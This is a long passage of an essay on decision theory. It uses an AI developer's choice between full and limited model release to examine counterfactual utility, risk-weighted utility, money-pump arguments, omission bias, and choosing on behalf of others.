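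The numbers in their example are also hard to believe. They use a formula of Bell's that adds 1 − exp(−λr) to the prize, where r is how much more the chosen option paid than the rejected one, and report that it fits the usual choices when λ is at least 0.003. At that value, winning nothing when the rejected option would have paid $4,000 feels as bad as losing about $163,000. The smallest λ that fits the usual choices is about 0.0023, and even then it feels as bad as losing about $10,500. The example proves that a counterfactual utility can represent the choices, but it is not a plausible account of how much people regret missing a prize.

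### Russian roulette and bail

Some statisticians have proposed counterfactual utilities to express the medical principle "first do no harm", so that killing a patient counts for more than failing to save one. *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) shows that such a utility can favor the more dangerous option. A player has a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and may switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. A life saved by switching counts half as much as one lost by switching. If the two risks are independent, switching prevents the player's death with probability 6/42 and causes it with probability 5/42. The value of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so under this utility the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

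A release decision can have the same structure. Suppose a full release would lower the total chance of an accident from 1/6 to 1/7 because the model helps other people prevent accidents, though it might also cause one. A developer who counts accidents they cause twice as heavily as accidents they prevent would limit access and accept the higher total risk.

Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can be reasonable in other settings. Suppose a judge must either release people awaiting trial or require cash bail. About 83% would avoid rearrest if released, and about 86% would under bail. If each person's outcome under release is independent of their outcome under bail, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge who thinks harm caused by the state is worse than harm it fails to prevent may prefer release.

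The example is only partly convincing. Cash bail is a burden on everyone who has to pay it, and a judge who considered that burden more than 1/42 as bad as a rearrest would also prefer release, without considering what would have happened otherwise. Gelman and Mikhaeil offer a closer parallel. One snakebite antidote fails for the one-sixth of patients who have a certain genetic condition, and another fails for the one-seventh who have a different condition. Switching to the second antidote saves more people, but particular patients die whom the first would have saved. Some people may object to that, whereas in Russian roulette no particular person is worse off for switching.

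Gelman and Mikhaeil therefore suggest treating chance differently from fixed facts about a person. In roulette, they calculate the probability of survival with each gun before applying the unequal weights. Switching now has a value of 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, so the player should switch. Koch and colleagues object that this can be done in more than one way. Writing the same payoffs as a product of survival and death before inserting the probabilities gives −1/21 again. They also show that a version of the proposal violates independence even over the complete descriptions. In roulette, the unequal weights also no longer affect the choice, because the player picks the gun with the better chance of survival. The weights still matter between groups with different prospects, which may be where a principle against doing harm belongs.

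In a short blog post in May 2026, also titled *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Gelman wrote that he did not see the appeal of such utilities and had never thought regret made sense as a concept in decision theory.

### Three treatments that run in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe a different problem, which arises only when there are at least three options. They imagine three treatments for tuberculosis and number the results from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

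| Treatment | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, death within a year (probability 1/6) | 4, latent tuberculosis (5/6) |
| Strong antibiotics | 2, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (1/2) | 5, cure with side effects (1/2) |
| Weak antibiotics | 3, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (5/6) | 6, cure without side effects (1/6) |

Suppose a doctor choosing between two treatments prefers the one more likely to give the patient the better outcome. Strong antibiotics have a probability between 1/2 and 2/3 of doing better than no treatment, and so do weak antibiotics of doing better than strong ones. But no treatment has a probability between 2/3 and 5/6 of doing better than weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones, would end up with a treatment that is probably worse than none. If the outcomes' numbers, 1 to 6,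 were their utilities, all three treatments would have an expected utility of 3.5.

Koch and colleagues answer that the doctor should compare all three options at once with a single utility, which always produces a transitive ranking. That is correct, but the ranking can depend on which options are on the list. Suppose results are independent and the doctor scores each option by the expected number of others it beats. Giving no treatment scores 1.11, strong antibiotics 1.00 and weak antibiotics 0.89. If weak antibiotics become unavailable and the doctor rescores the other two, strong antibiotics score 7/12 and no treatment 5/12. Removing the lowest-scoring option reverses the order of the other two, much as adding a reckless option did under minimax regret.

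The first ranking also puts giving no treatment at the top, although it is the only option that leads to deaths within a year. The score counts how often one option beats another, but not by how much. A counterfactual utility that included the size of each difference could avoid that result, but the ranking could still depend on which options are listed.

### What data can reveal

A clinical trial shows how often patients survive under each treatment, but not what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. Trials can therefore give only a range for the probability of harm, unless researchers assume how a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related. For strong antibiotics compared with no treatment, that range is 1/3 to 1/2.

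Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, prove that researchers can avoid such assumptions only if the loss is *additive*, a sum of separate terms, one for each option's result. With two options, an additive loss always ranks policies the same way as some ordinary loss that leaves out what would have happened. Suppose the developer's utility is the value of the actual result minus b times the value of the rejected option's result. Full release then leads by 1.2 × (1 + b) in both versions, so this kind of regret cannot change the advice.

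With three or more options, an additive loss can lead to choices that no ordinary loss would produce. Koch and Imai's example is a judge who can release, supervise or detain a person, and who regrets a harsh decision when a milder one would have been enough. A developer choosing between full release and limited access has only two options, so ordinary utilities can reproduce any effect of counterfactual considerations on the advice, unless those considerations also depend on something no trial can measure. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, similarly argue that analyses of harm with and without counterfactuals lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings.

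An adviser can learn little about the penalty from the developer's choices either. Limiting access in version A suggests that, if the model is unsafe, releasing it is more than 200 points worse than limiting access. This could mean that the accident is 120 points worse than D, or that M comes with 120 points of relief at avoiding an accident. Koch and colleagues show that choices within a single situation can never distinguish such cases, even when the probabilities are known. The adviser would have to ask the developer to compare situations, for example whether an accident they caused is worse than one they could not have prevented, and by how much.

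### Whether redescription makes independence empty

If an analyst may describe outcomes in any way and choose their utilities afterwards, no pair of choices can violate independence. The axiom then gives no grounds for criticising or defending the developer's choices, because any choices, even foolish ones, would satisfy it.

Mongin and Baccelli make a narrower objection. Independence implied that a developer who limits access in version A should also limit it in version B. Giving the accident a separate utility in version A removes that connection, so the theory allows all four combinations of choices. The theory is then consistent with the Allais pattern but doesn't predict it. Theories of regret and disappointment do better because they specify when the pattern should appear.

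A redescription can still make predictions unless the analyst may choose a new penalty after each surprising choice. Suppose a developer explains their caution in version A by a penalty of 130 on the accident. If the chance that the model is unsafe then falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance that it is safe rises to 10.5%, full release leads by 1.7 points before the penalty and 1.05 after it, so the developer should release. If they still limit access, the penalty would have to be above 340, so 130 cannot be the whole explanation.

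Broome's rule limits which distinctions an analyst may draw, but it does not fix the size of any penalty. Under it, a developer could not treat accidents in version A as worse only because they occur in version A. The rule therefore answers the charge that independence is empty, but the content it gives the axiom comes from judgments about what is worth caring about. Two advisers could accept every axiom and still disagree about whether the developer violates independence, because one thinks a lost guarantee makes an accident worse and the other does not. The axiom can therefore no longer settle the dispute about guarantees.

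Koch and colleagues do not impose such a rule. They say statisticians should not tell decision-makers which utilities to adopt or which outcomes to consider. This is a reasonable limit on a statistician's role, but without the rule, their theorem shows only that the preferences are consistent. A board still has to decide whether those preferences are justified.

### Counting a feeling twice

An analyst who redescribes outcomes and also changes the decision rule risks counting the same thing twice. Gelman and Mikhaeil illustrate this with two lotteries that each give a 60% overall chance of $100. The first has a single stage. The second pays $100 half the time and otherwise leads to another lottery with a 20% chance of $100. If a person deducts 10% from the value of any lottery because it is uncertain, the first is worth $54 and the second $53.10. The second is worth less only because the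 deduction applies at both stages.

Counting the same disappointment twice can also change a release decision. Suppose the developer in version A expects to be bitterly disappointed by an accident, and the adviser records this as a penalty of 60. Full release is then worth 80.6, compared with 80 for limited access. If the adviser instead leaves the outcomes unchanged and uses the disappointment rule with k = 0.5, full release is worth about 80.3, which is still better than limited access. Using both the penalty and the rule lowers the value of full release to about 79.6, so the adviser would recommend limited access. That recommendation is wrong if both adjustments represent the same disappointment.

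The measured value of M can also include a penalty. The usual question is what chance of G, with D otherwise, would be as good as M for certain. The developer could certainly have avoided an accident in that gamble by choosing M, so the answer may already include regret. A developer who values M at 80 and has a penalty of exactly 120 would answer 10/11, and the adviser would record M as 90.9. The options then tie in version A, which is correct. If the adviser then subtracts 120 for a self-caused accident, limited access appears to lead by 1.2 points. Even without that subtraction, the recorded 90.9 also makes the options tie in version B, where a developer with a smaller penalty would prefer to release.

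A developer may expect to feel remorse and may also give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as Buchak's theory allows. An adviser can correctly adjust for both if the two adjustments represent different things. The adviser should first set the utilities of outcomes with feelings such as remorse included, then infer extra weight on bad outcomes only from caution that those utilities don't explain.

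## Decisions made in stages, and testing before release

The calculations so far treat a release as a single decision, made before the developer learns anything. In practice, developers can often wait for news or run a test first. Someone who maximizes expected utility can plan what to do after each possible result and will still want to follow the plan when the result arrives. A developer who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may want to abandon their plan, even if it accounted for everything that happened.

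### A change of mind in version A

Suppose the regulator in version A announces its decision before the developer chooses. If it restricts the model, the result is M. Otherwise, the developer chooses between M for certain and a release with a 10/11 chance of G.

A developer who follows Buchak's REU with r(p) = p² values a plan to limit access at 80 and a plan to release if permitted at 78.6, so they plan to limit access. If the regulator then announces that it will not restrict the model, the value of release rises to 82.6 while limited access stays at 80, so the developer now wants to release, despite having learned nothing about whether the model is safe.

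Dynamic consistency means carrying out, at each later stage, the plan judged best at the start. Unlike this developer, an expected-utility maximizer is dynamically consistent. It ignores outcomes the options share when comparing them, so it prefers full release both before and after the announcement.

Anyone with the Allais pattern faces a similar problem if they consider only what can still happen. Once they know that no outside event will occur, versions A and B present the same choice. A developer who planned to limit access in A and release in B must then abandon one of those plans, unless they are now indifferent between limiting access and releasing. Which plan they abandon depends on their decision rule. Under Gul's disappointment rule with β = 2, the remaining gamble on G is worth only 76.9, so the developer limits access in both versions, abandoning the plan to release in B.

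In *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, Gul and Lantto (1990) defend three requirements on choices made in stages and prove that each is equivalent to betweenness. Gul's rule satisfies betweenness, but REU does not. Betweenness prevents the change of mind in version A, because a mixture of M with something better than M must also be better than M. It doesn't prevent the change of mind in version B.

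### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A naive developer adopts the best plan without asking whether they will follow it. In version A, they plan to limit access, but they release if the regulator allows it, so they end up carrying out the plan they ranked lower.

A sophisticated developer works backwards from the last choice. They foresee that they would release if permitted, so they don't count on limiting access unless something will stop them from releasing. They would give up to 1.39 points for such a restraint, perhaps a contract that rules out a full release.

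A resolute developer plans to limit access and then does so, even though nothing binds the developer to the plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*.

| Developer | Conduct in version A | Value judged at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to limit access, releases if permitted | 78.6 |
| Sophisticated, without a contract | Expects to release if permitted | 78.6 |
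| Sophisticated, with a contract | Pays to rule out release | 80 minus the price |
| Resolute | Limits access as planned | 80 |

### Refusing free information

Suppose the developer can either commit to limited access today or wait, at no cost, to hear the regulator's decision before choosing. Committing today is worth 80. Waiting is worth 78.6 to a sophisticated developer, because they expect to release if permitted. They would therefore refuse the information and even pay a little to avoid it. Hope could also lead a developer to refuse a test, but the refusal here doesn't depend on how they feel about waiting.

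The developer may refuse a safety test for the same reason. Suppose no outside event is possible and the model has a 70% chance of being safe. With r(p) = p², full release is worth 49, so without a test the developer limits access. A free test passes half of such models. A model that passes has a 90% chance of being safe, and one that fails has a 50% chance. The developer would release after a pass, because full release is then worth 81, and would limit access after a failure.

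Before the test, this policy offers a 45% chance of G, a 50% chance of M and a 5% chance of D. Its value is 0.95² × 80 + 0.45² × 20 = 76.25, compared with 80 for limiting access without the test. A sophisticated developer therefore refuses the test. An expected-utility maximizer would gain from the test, because release after a pass is worth 90 and limited access after a failure is worth 80, which average 85.

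An expected-utility maximizer never pays to avoid free information that affects only their own choice. After each test result, they can pick an option at least as good as the one they would have chosen without the test, and the value of taking the test is the average of the values after each result. REU does not average in this way. In the example, the value to the developer would be 81 after a pass and 80 after a failure, but the whole policy is worth less than either. Even an expected-utility maximizer might pay to avoid a test if its result could leak to a rival or create legal liability.

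A defender of REU could reply that the test is risky because one in ten models that pass is unsafe. That is a fair reason to be wary of the test, but the same developer would prefer to release after a pass, so refusing the test makes sense only as protection against their own later judgment.

The problem also arises only for moderately informative tests. If the test still passes half of the models, the developer releases after a pass if a passing model has more than about an 89.4% chance of being safe, but accepts the test in advance only if that chance is above about 94.4%. A resolute developer can accept any free test, because they can plan to ignore a pass that isn't reassuring enough.

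### The money-pump argument

The contract that a sophisticated developer would buy also supports an argument for independence. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, counts someone as money-pumped if they pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance which choices they would face. Suppose the contract costs 1 point. The developer signs, because M minus 1 is worth 79, which is better than 78.6. But they could have had M in every state for free by not signing and then limiting access.

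Gustafsson spells out the premises needed to get from such cases to independence. Applied to this one, they are:

1. The developer predicts later choices and takes them into account.
2. If someone prefers one option to another, there is some small price they would pay to get it.
3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen from that point on (*separability*).
4. A rational person who knows which choices are coming does not pay for what they could keep for free.
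5. The sequence of choices is possible.
6. If some preferences would force a person to act irrationally in one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

This pump doesn't work on a developer who is exactly indifferent after the outside event has been ruled out. Gustafsson has another that works on anyone with the Allais pattern. Suppose a coin toss determines which version the developer faces. The developer starts with an arrangement to release fully if it is version A and limit access if it is version B. After the toss, a trader will offer to reverse the resulting choice for 0.02 points. With r(p) = p², the developer would accept the offer in both versions.

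Reversing both choices leaves the overall probabilities unchanged, at 5% for G, 50% for M and 45% for D. The developer foresees paying 0.02 for nothing, so they pay the trader 0.01 at the start to go away. They could have kept the arrangement for free by refusing every offer. This argument also assumes that the developer prefers the cheaper of two gambles that differ only in their fees. Gustafsson notes that Buchak accepts an even stronger principle.

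In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond used decisions made in stages to argue for the independence axiom. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the case in terms of regret. By regret he means having made a mistake that should have been apparent beforehand, not bad luck or the painful feeling that regret theory describes. He requires a person's preferences to explain how the person avoids such mistakes in every finite decision tree, including any part of a tree that starts midway. He proves that preferences can do this only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and a version of the sure-thing principle.

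Hammond treats the remaining part of a tree as a decision in its own right, which has the same effect as assuming separability. According to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who quotes him, Hammond began his 1988 paper by calling the hypothesis that acts are valued by their consequences "almost unquestioned". His critics can accept that hypothesis and still object that the consequences of a whole plan include those on branches that did not occur.

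### Taking past risks into account

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that risks a person has already borne remain relevant to later choices. On this view, a developer who learns that the regulator will not intervene should still count the 89% chance that it would have intervened. The developer still compares 80 with 78.6, so they limit access as planned and have no reason to pay for a contract.

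In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than simply choose who gets it, as with the kidney in Diamond's example. If the coin lands heads, she gives the treat to Abigail and does not want to toss again, so the toss still matters after it is over. Gustafsson replies that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from her getting it unfairly, so separability holds once the outcomes are fully described.

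This seems right about the mother, but it helps the developer only if a past chance of regulation gives the developer a similar reason to care. Suppose one developer faces version A and another faces version B, and each learns that no outside event will occur, which leaves them with the same choice. If both follow Machina's advice, the first limits access and the second releases, because of different events that did not happen. The main drawback of rejecting separability is that it is difficult to explain to the people exposed to the risk why those events should matter.

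Gustafsson also asks why a resolute developer would follow the plan once they prefer release, and he rejects each of the answers in the literature. If they limit access while preferring, all things considered, to release, they act against their own preferences. If adopting the plan changes their preferences, they avoid exploitation only by giving up the preferences they were defending. If the plan makes them unable to release, as when Odysseus had himself tied to the mast, the decision has changed, because being bound is a separate option that may have its own drawbacks.

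The developer might instead value sticking to a plan for its own sake, either as a separate preference about which preferences to act on or as part of each outcome. Gustafsson answers that any such value belongs in the description of the outcomes, and that having made a plan is not in itself a reason to value following it. A weaker proposal is to keep to a plan only when one doesn't prefer to abandon it, but this would not stop the developer in version A from releasing.

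### A current version of the dispute

In *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Ihor defends resolute choice. He argues that independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation, because someone who always carries out their plans can't be made to pay for switching. He originally claimed that sophisticated choice gives the same protection, but added a correction after the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that sophisticated choosers can still pay for what they could have kept for free.

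Thornley also raised Gustafsson's dilemma between acting against one's preferences and changing them. Ihor replied that a person can have preferences about the whole course of events, and that these preferences stay the same throughout. In version A, a developer with such preferences would never come to prefer release. This answers the dilemma, but only by letting possibilities that are no longer open affect the choice, so the developer still has to justify treating identical remaining decisions differently.

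Ihor's main example is ergodicity economics, a theory that recommends maximizing the long-run growth of one's wealth. One commenter replied that people who obey independence also keep to their plans, so the example would have to include a conflict between the plan and what looks best later. Another argued that maximizing the expected logarithm of final wealth leads to the same choices without violating independence. Ihor answered that the two rules differ when gains add up instead of compounding. Even if he is right, the post gives no clear case of the conflict the first commenter asked for, though Version A with r(p) = p² is one.

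Opponents can reject other premises instead. A naive chooser rejects the need for foresight, but then ends up with a plan they ranked lower. A sophisticated chooser can accept the fee as a reasonable price for controlling their later choices, but must then defend paying for something they could have had for free. Another commenter denied that being exploitable in some sequences of choices shows what to choose in a single decision. That objection defends the Allais pattern in decisions without stages, but it is less helpful to a developer who expects test results between stages.

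The money-pump argument also does not rule out some extreme forms of caution. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, a paper on whether advanced AI systems would behave like expected-utility maximizers, Bales (2023) notes that nobody has given an argument of this kind for continuity. A developer who minimizes the chance of the worst outcome, and considers other outcomes only to break ties, satisfies independence but violates continuity. They would limit access in both versions even if release added only a one-in-a-billion risk of an accident. Gustafsson concedes that nobody can use a money pump to lead such a person to a sure loss.

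### Planning a staged release

An adviser doesn't have to settle this dispute to help a developer plan a staged release. If the developer can commit to a plan, the reason for refusing a free test disappears. One available plan is to ignore the result, so the test can't make the developer worse off by their own initial judgment.

The plan should state what the developer will do after each possible result, including an inconclusive one. In the earlier example, where half of the models pass and no outside event is possible, the developer has to decide what probability of being safe is high enough to release a passing model.

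| Rule for release after a pass | Chance of safety required |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 80% |
| REU, applied after the result | 89.4% |
| REU, applied before the test | 94.4% |

A developer who follows REU and sets the standard in advance can accept every free test. If a passing model has a 96% chance of being safe, the plan to release after a pass is worth 81.4, more than 80. If the chance is only 90%, the plan requires limited access even after a pass. Without a written standard, the developer would probably release in that case too. An expected-utility maximizer would set the same standard before and after the test, so they lose little by writing it down.

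The plan should also specify who may change it and on what grounds. Hammond sets aside consequences that a person could not have predicted because they were missing from the original decision tree. If users discover a kind of failure nobody had considered, the developer has a good reason to reconsider under any of these theories. A result the plan already covers is a much weaker reason, since the developer chose the response knowing that result might occur. Anyone who proposes a change should therefore have to identify a fact the plan does not cover.

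The people who approve changes should be independent of the team that wants to release, because that team may find release more attractive once the regulator has declined to act. A contract with an outside party binds the developer more firmly. But in version A such a contract is worth at most 1.39 points, and one that also blocked justified changes could easily lose more than that.

Making a release easy to halt but hard to start prevents the change of mind in version A. It does not prevent the one in version B, where a developer who follows Gul's rule plans to release and then wants to limit access. A board that knows which plans it is likely to abandon can require independent approval before abandoning them.

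## Deciding on behalf of other people

The earlier calculations used the developer's regret, hope and attitude to risk. But in a real release, most of the people an accident would harm have no part in the decision. An adviser therefore has to ask whether the developer's feelings should count, and whose attitude to risk should govern the choice.

### Whose feelings count

Suppose ten executives approve a release that leads to a serious accident. A million people each lose a year of healthy life, and each executive feels regret as bad as losing ten years. The regret is equivalent to 100 lost years and the accident causes a million, so counting the regret makes the accident worse by one part in 10,000. If the 100 points between D and G in the release problem represent those million years, the regret is worth 0.01 of a point. The advice in version A would reverse only with a penalty of more than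 120 points, which means each executive's regret would have to be as bad as losing more than 120,000 years.

The same regret can still determine what the executives do, because they bear all of it and almost none of the harm. If the accident strikes a million of the world's eight billion people at random, each executive's expected share of the harm is 1/8,000 of a year, or about an hour. An executive who thinks mainly of herself will give far more weight to the ten years. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, call justifying a choice this way a kind of selfishness, since the regret "is felt by the decision maker, not those who die".

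The public's feelings can matter much more because so many people have them. In version A, full release leads by 1.2 points, or 12,000 years on this scale. If full release made a hundred million people worry for slightly over an hour each, their distress would cancel that lead. An adviser who counts this worry should also count the hopes of people who expect to benefit.

An executive's anticipated regret can also be evidence that the analysis has left something out. She may expect unbearable remorse because the people harmed never agreed to the risk, or because they had nothing to gain from the model. The adviser should then add consent or fairness to the analysis directly, weighted by how much it matters to those people. The adviser can ask her whether she would still feel remorse if everyone harmed had agreed to the risk, and if most of it would disappear, the analysis probably left out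 consent. If it would disappear only when nobody could trace the decision to her, she is probably worried about blame.

### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Omission bias is the tendency to treat harm from acting as worse than equal or greater harm from not acting. In Ritov and Baron's first experiment, 53 students considered a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills some children itself. The students chose the highest vaccine death rate at which the government should run a compulsory program. A vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000 saves lives overall, yet 23% of the students would accept no vaccine deaths, 57% set limits between 1 and 8, and only 9% answered 9 or 10.

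Some of this caution may reflect a dislike of compulsion. A second version of the question isolates the bias better, because the vaccine killed only children who would have died of the flu anyway. The number of lives saved at each rate was the same as before, but 47% of the students accepted the highest rate offered, 9 in 10,000. In the first version, many students seem to have objected to killing a child who would otherwise have lived, even to save a larger number of others.

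Ritov and Baron consider this a mistake. If the vaccine would kill five children and the flu would kill ten, all drawn at random from the same population, each child is twice as likely to die without the vaccine and would want it. The argument is strong for vaccines but weaker for a release that could harm people who get little from the model.

Someone who accepts at most five vaccine deaths to prevent ten flu deaths treats one death she causes as equal to two she allows. In the release problem, the expected opportunity loss is 0.8 for full release and 2 for limited access, so the developer should release unless they weight harm they cause more than 2.5 times as heavily as benefits they withhold. Some people's weights are higher than that. KVNF (2015), a public radio station, reports that parents who objected to the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus would accept, on average,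 only 2.4 deaths from a flu vaccine to prevent 10 from flu, which implies a weight of about 4.2. A developer with that weight limits access in both versions of the problem, so omission bias does not produce the Allais pattern.

Later research supports the existence of the bias. A meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for morality and blame than for decisions, and tests for publication bias gave mixed results. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists a successful replication with 313 people of a related experiment by Spranca, Minsk and Baron, though that experiment concerned moral judgments, not vaccination.

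There is less evidence about officials. Spranca et al. asked people to choose between a treatment with a 15% risk of death and a disease with a 20% risk. In 13% of cases, people refused the treatment to avoid responsibility for deaths, and the effect was equally strong when they imagined being a public-health official. However, these participants only imagined the role, and Ritov and Baron cite other work in which people in positions of responsibility had the opposite bias.

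Officials and companies can also have reasons for caution other than bias. Ritov and Baron note that American law held manufacturers liable for injuries from vaccines they made, but not for failing to make them. The vaccine those parents objected to had only one US manufacturer in 1987, which set aside 70% of the vaccine's price for legal claims. A developer with similar liability could limit access even if its executives saw no moral difference between causing harm and allowing it.

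### Drug approval

If drug regulators approve an ineffective drug, patients suffer its side effects for nothing, and if they reject an effective one, patients go without treatment. The usual standard of evidence allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug passes its trial, whatever the disease.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, instead used data on the burden of each disease in the United States to calculate the threshold that minimizes the expected harm from the two errors. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few treatments, the best threshold was roughly 25%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was a little over 1%. By this measure, the usual threshold is too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others.

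To illustrate the method, suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, the trial's result follows a normal distribution, and a drug that works passes the usual 2.5% threshold 80% of the time. The best cutoff is the result at which approving and rejecting have the same expected loss, because rejecting is better below that point and approving is better above it.

| Relative loss | Best chance of passing an ineffective drug | Resulting chance of failing an effective drug |
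|---|---|---|
| Approving an ineffective drug is five times as bad | 2.4% | 20.5% |
| Both errors are equally bad | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Rejecting an effective drug is five times as bad | 20.5% | 2.4% |

In this trial, the usual standard is right only if approving an ineffective drug is nearly five times as bad as rejecting an effective one. An official could also choose that standard because of omission bias, counting harm from approved drugs five times as heavily when both errors are equally bad for patients. The patients' expected loss would then be about 42% higher than at the 8.1% threshold. If officials state the losses they assign to each error, other people can challenge that weight, which they can't see from a fixed 2.5% threshold.

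### A cautious default

People who agree on the possible losses and their probabilities can still disagree about how much extra weight the worst outcomes deserve. If Buchak is right that many of these attitudes to risk are reasonable, a developer has no obvious reason to impose their own on everyone else.

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends the Risk Principle, under which someone who chooses for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. The person affected then can't complain that they would have given more weight to avoiding a bad result. Buchak compares this to driving a carpool. A driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them with broken seat belts, but doesn't need it to make them late by fixing the belts first.

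She applies the principle to a simplified choice about carbon emissions, in which a climate disaster has a utility of −10,000 for future people. The last two columns show the value of each policy to future people.

| Policy | Chance of disaster | Utility otherwise | Expected utility | REU with r(p) = p^2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted emissions | 5% | 500 | −25 | −764 |
| Limited emissions | 1% | 0 | −100 | −248 |

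An exponent of 2.5 is close to the most cautious attitude that Buchak considers reasonable, but limiting emissions is the better choice at any exponent above about 1.18. Present people lose only 1,000 in a disaster, so they prefer unrestricted emissions even at 2.5. Buchak argues that future people should prevail because they are at least as numerous and have more at stake.

Buchak's principle treats complaints unequally. A person who gets a mediocre result could complain that a bolder choice might have given them something far better, and Buchak admits that she does not know why this complaint should count for less. Pettigrew finds the principle too strong because it would forbid taking a risk for someone even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that they would refuse it. He would give cautious attitudes extra weight only where someone might suffer harm, and would still take into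 account the evidence about what people prefer.

Pettigrew supports this with the case of eight climbers roped together, whose leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to continue. He thinks she should turn back even though five of the eight would accept the danger to reach the summit. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest that people who agree with him may really be objecting to exposing others to a serious risk of harm without their consent. They point out that a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has consented to it, even without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk. This seems the better explanation, and it makes people's consent more important than their risk functions. It doesn't make a release easier to justify, since millions of people can't all consent to one.

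### The group's gamble and each person's prospects

A cautious developer also has to decide whether to add up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and apply the risk function to the totals, or to apply the function to each person's prospects and then add up the results. With a fixed population and shared probabilities, the two approaches agree under expected utility but can differ under REU.

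Suppose a million people each face the gambles of version A, and r(p) = p². If their results are independent, full release will almost certainly produce a total close to 81.2 points per person, so the approach based on totals favors full release. The individual approach favors limited access, because each person's gamble is worth only 78.6 points. If everyone shares the same result, both approaches favor limited access.

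Both approaches miss something. If people's results are independent, about 10,000 people will almost certainly suffer D after a full release, and a developer who looks only at the total can treat this as routine. Looking only at individuals makes this case seem no different from a 1% chance that all million people suffer D at once.

Mogensen illustrates the conflict with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both have the Allais preferences. The version of his example below uses the outcomes of the release problem.

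| Policy and person | Probability 0.89 | Probability 0.10 | Probability 0.01 | REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy, Afryea | M | M | M | 80 |
| First policy, Beom-seok | D | G | D | 1.00 |
| Second policy, Afryea | M | G | D | 78.6 |
| Second policy, Beom-seok | D | M | M | 0.97 |

Both people prefer the first policy. But the two policies give the same total in every column (80, 180 and 80), so a developer who looks only at totals has no reason to choose the first over the second. Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes to risk clearly requires the first policy. He adds that this respect cannot come from a concern for good outcomes alone, because the outcomes are equally good under both policies.

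Kowalczyk and Venkatesh draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar example. They think that an impartial policymaker should be indifferent, and that it would be hard to justify the first policy to a third person who had to pay something for it. The most promising response, they think, is to deny that a person's attitude to risk shows what is in her best interest. Other people would then have little reason to defer to that attitude, unless they are her legal or elected representatives.

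Following everyone's preferences can also guarantee lower total utility. In an example of Pettigrew's, option A gives Ann 12 or −8 on a coin toss and gives Bob 0, while option B gives Ann 1 and gives Bob the same gamble. Ann maximizes expected utility, so she values the gamble at 2 and prefers it to a certain 1. Bob is slightly cautious, with r(p) = p^1.4, and values the gamble at −0.42, so he prefers a certain 0. Both therefore prefer A, although B produces one more unit in total however the coin lands.

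According to Mogensen, Pettigrew replied to him in 2023 that a decision-maker has to justify the choice of risk function to the people affected, but not the resulting decision. Mogensen answers that this would not satisfy Afryea and Beom-seok. Every risk function rates the two policies as equally good when applied to the totals, so a developer who chose the second could not claim to have taken their attitudes into account. Mogensen seems right about what respect requires, but Pettigrew's example shows that meeting this requirement has a drawback.

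In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak argues that the interests of the worse off should count for more. She derives this from what people would choose if they did not know which person they would be. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that, when outcomes are uncertain, her method can violate unanimous preferences and recommend choices that guarantee worse distributions.

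### Caution and human extinction

Pettigrew applies the approach based on totals to the future of humanity. His target is longtermism, the view that ensuring a long and good future is the most urgent global priority. One unit of utility in his model is a year of extraordinarily happy human life.

| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
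| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can lower or raise the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other probabilities change in proportion. Lowering it adds about a billion units of expected utility, mainly because a long happy future is 100 times as likely as a long miserable one.

With r(p) = p^1.5, the weight on the happy future falls to about 1 in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable one rises to 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future then has nearly five times the weight of the happy one, so the donor should raise the probability of extinction. In this model the advice reverses at an exponent of about 1.4, which is less cautious than the r(p) = p² used for the release problem.

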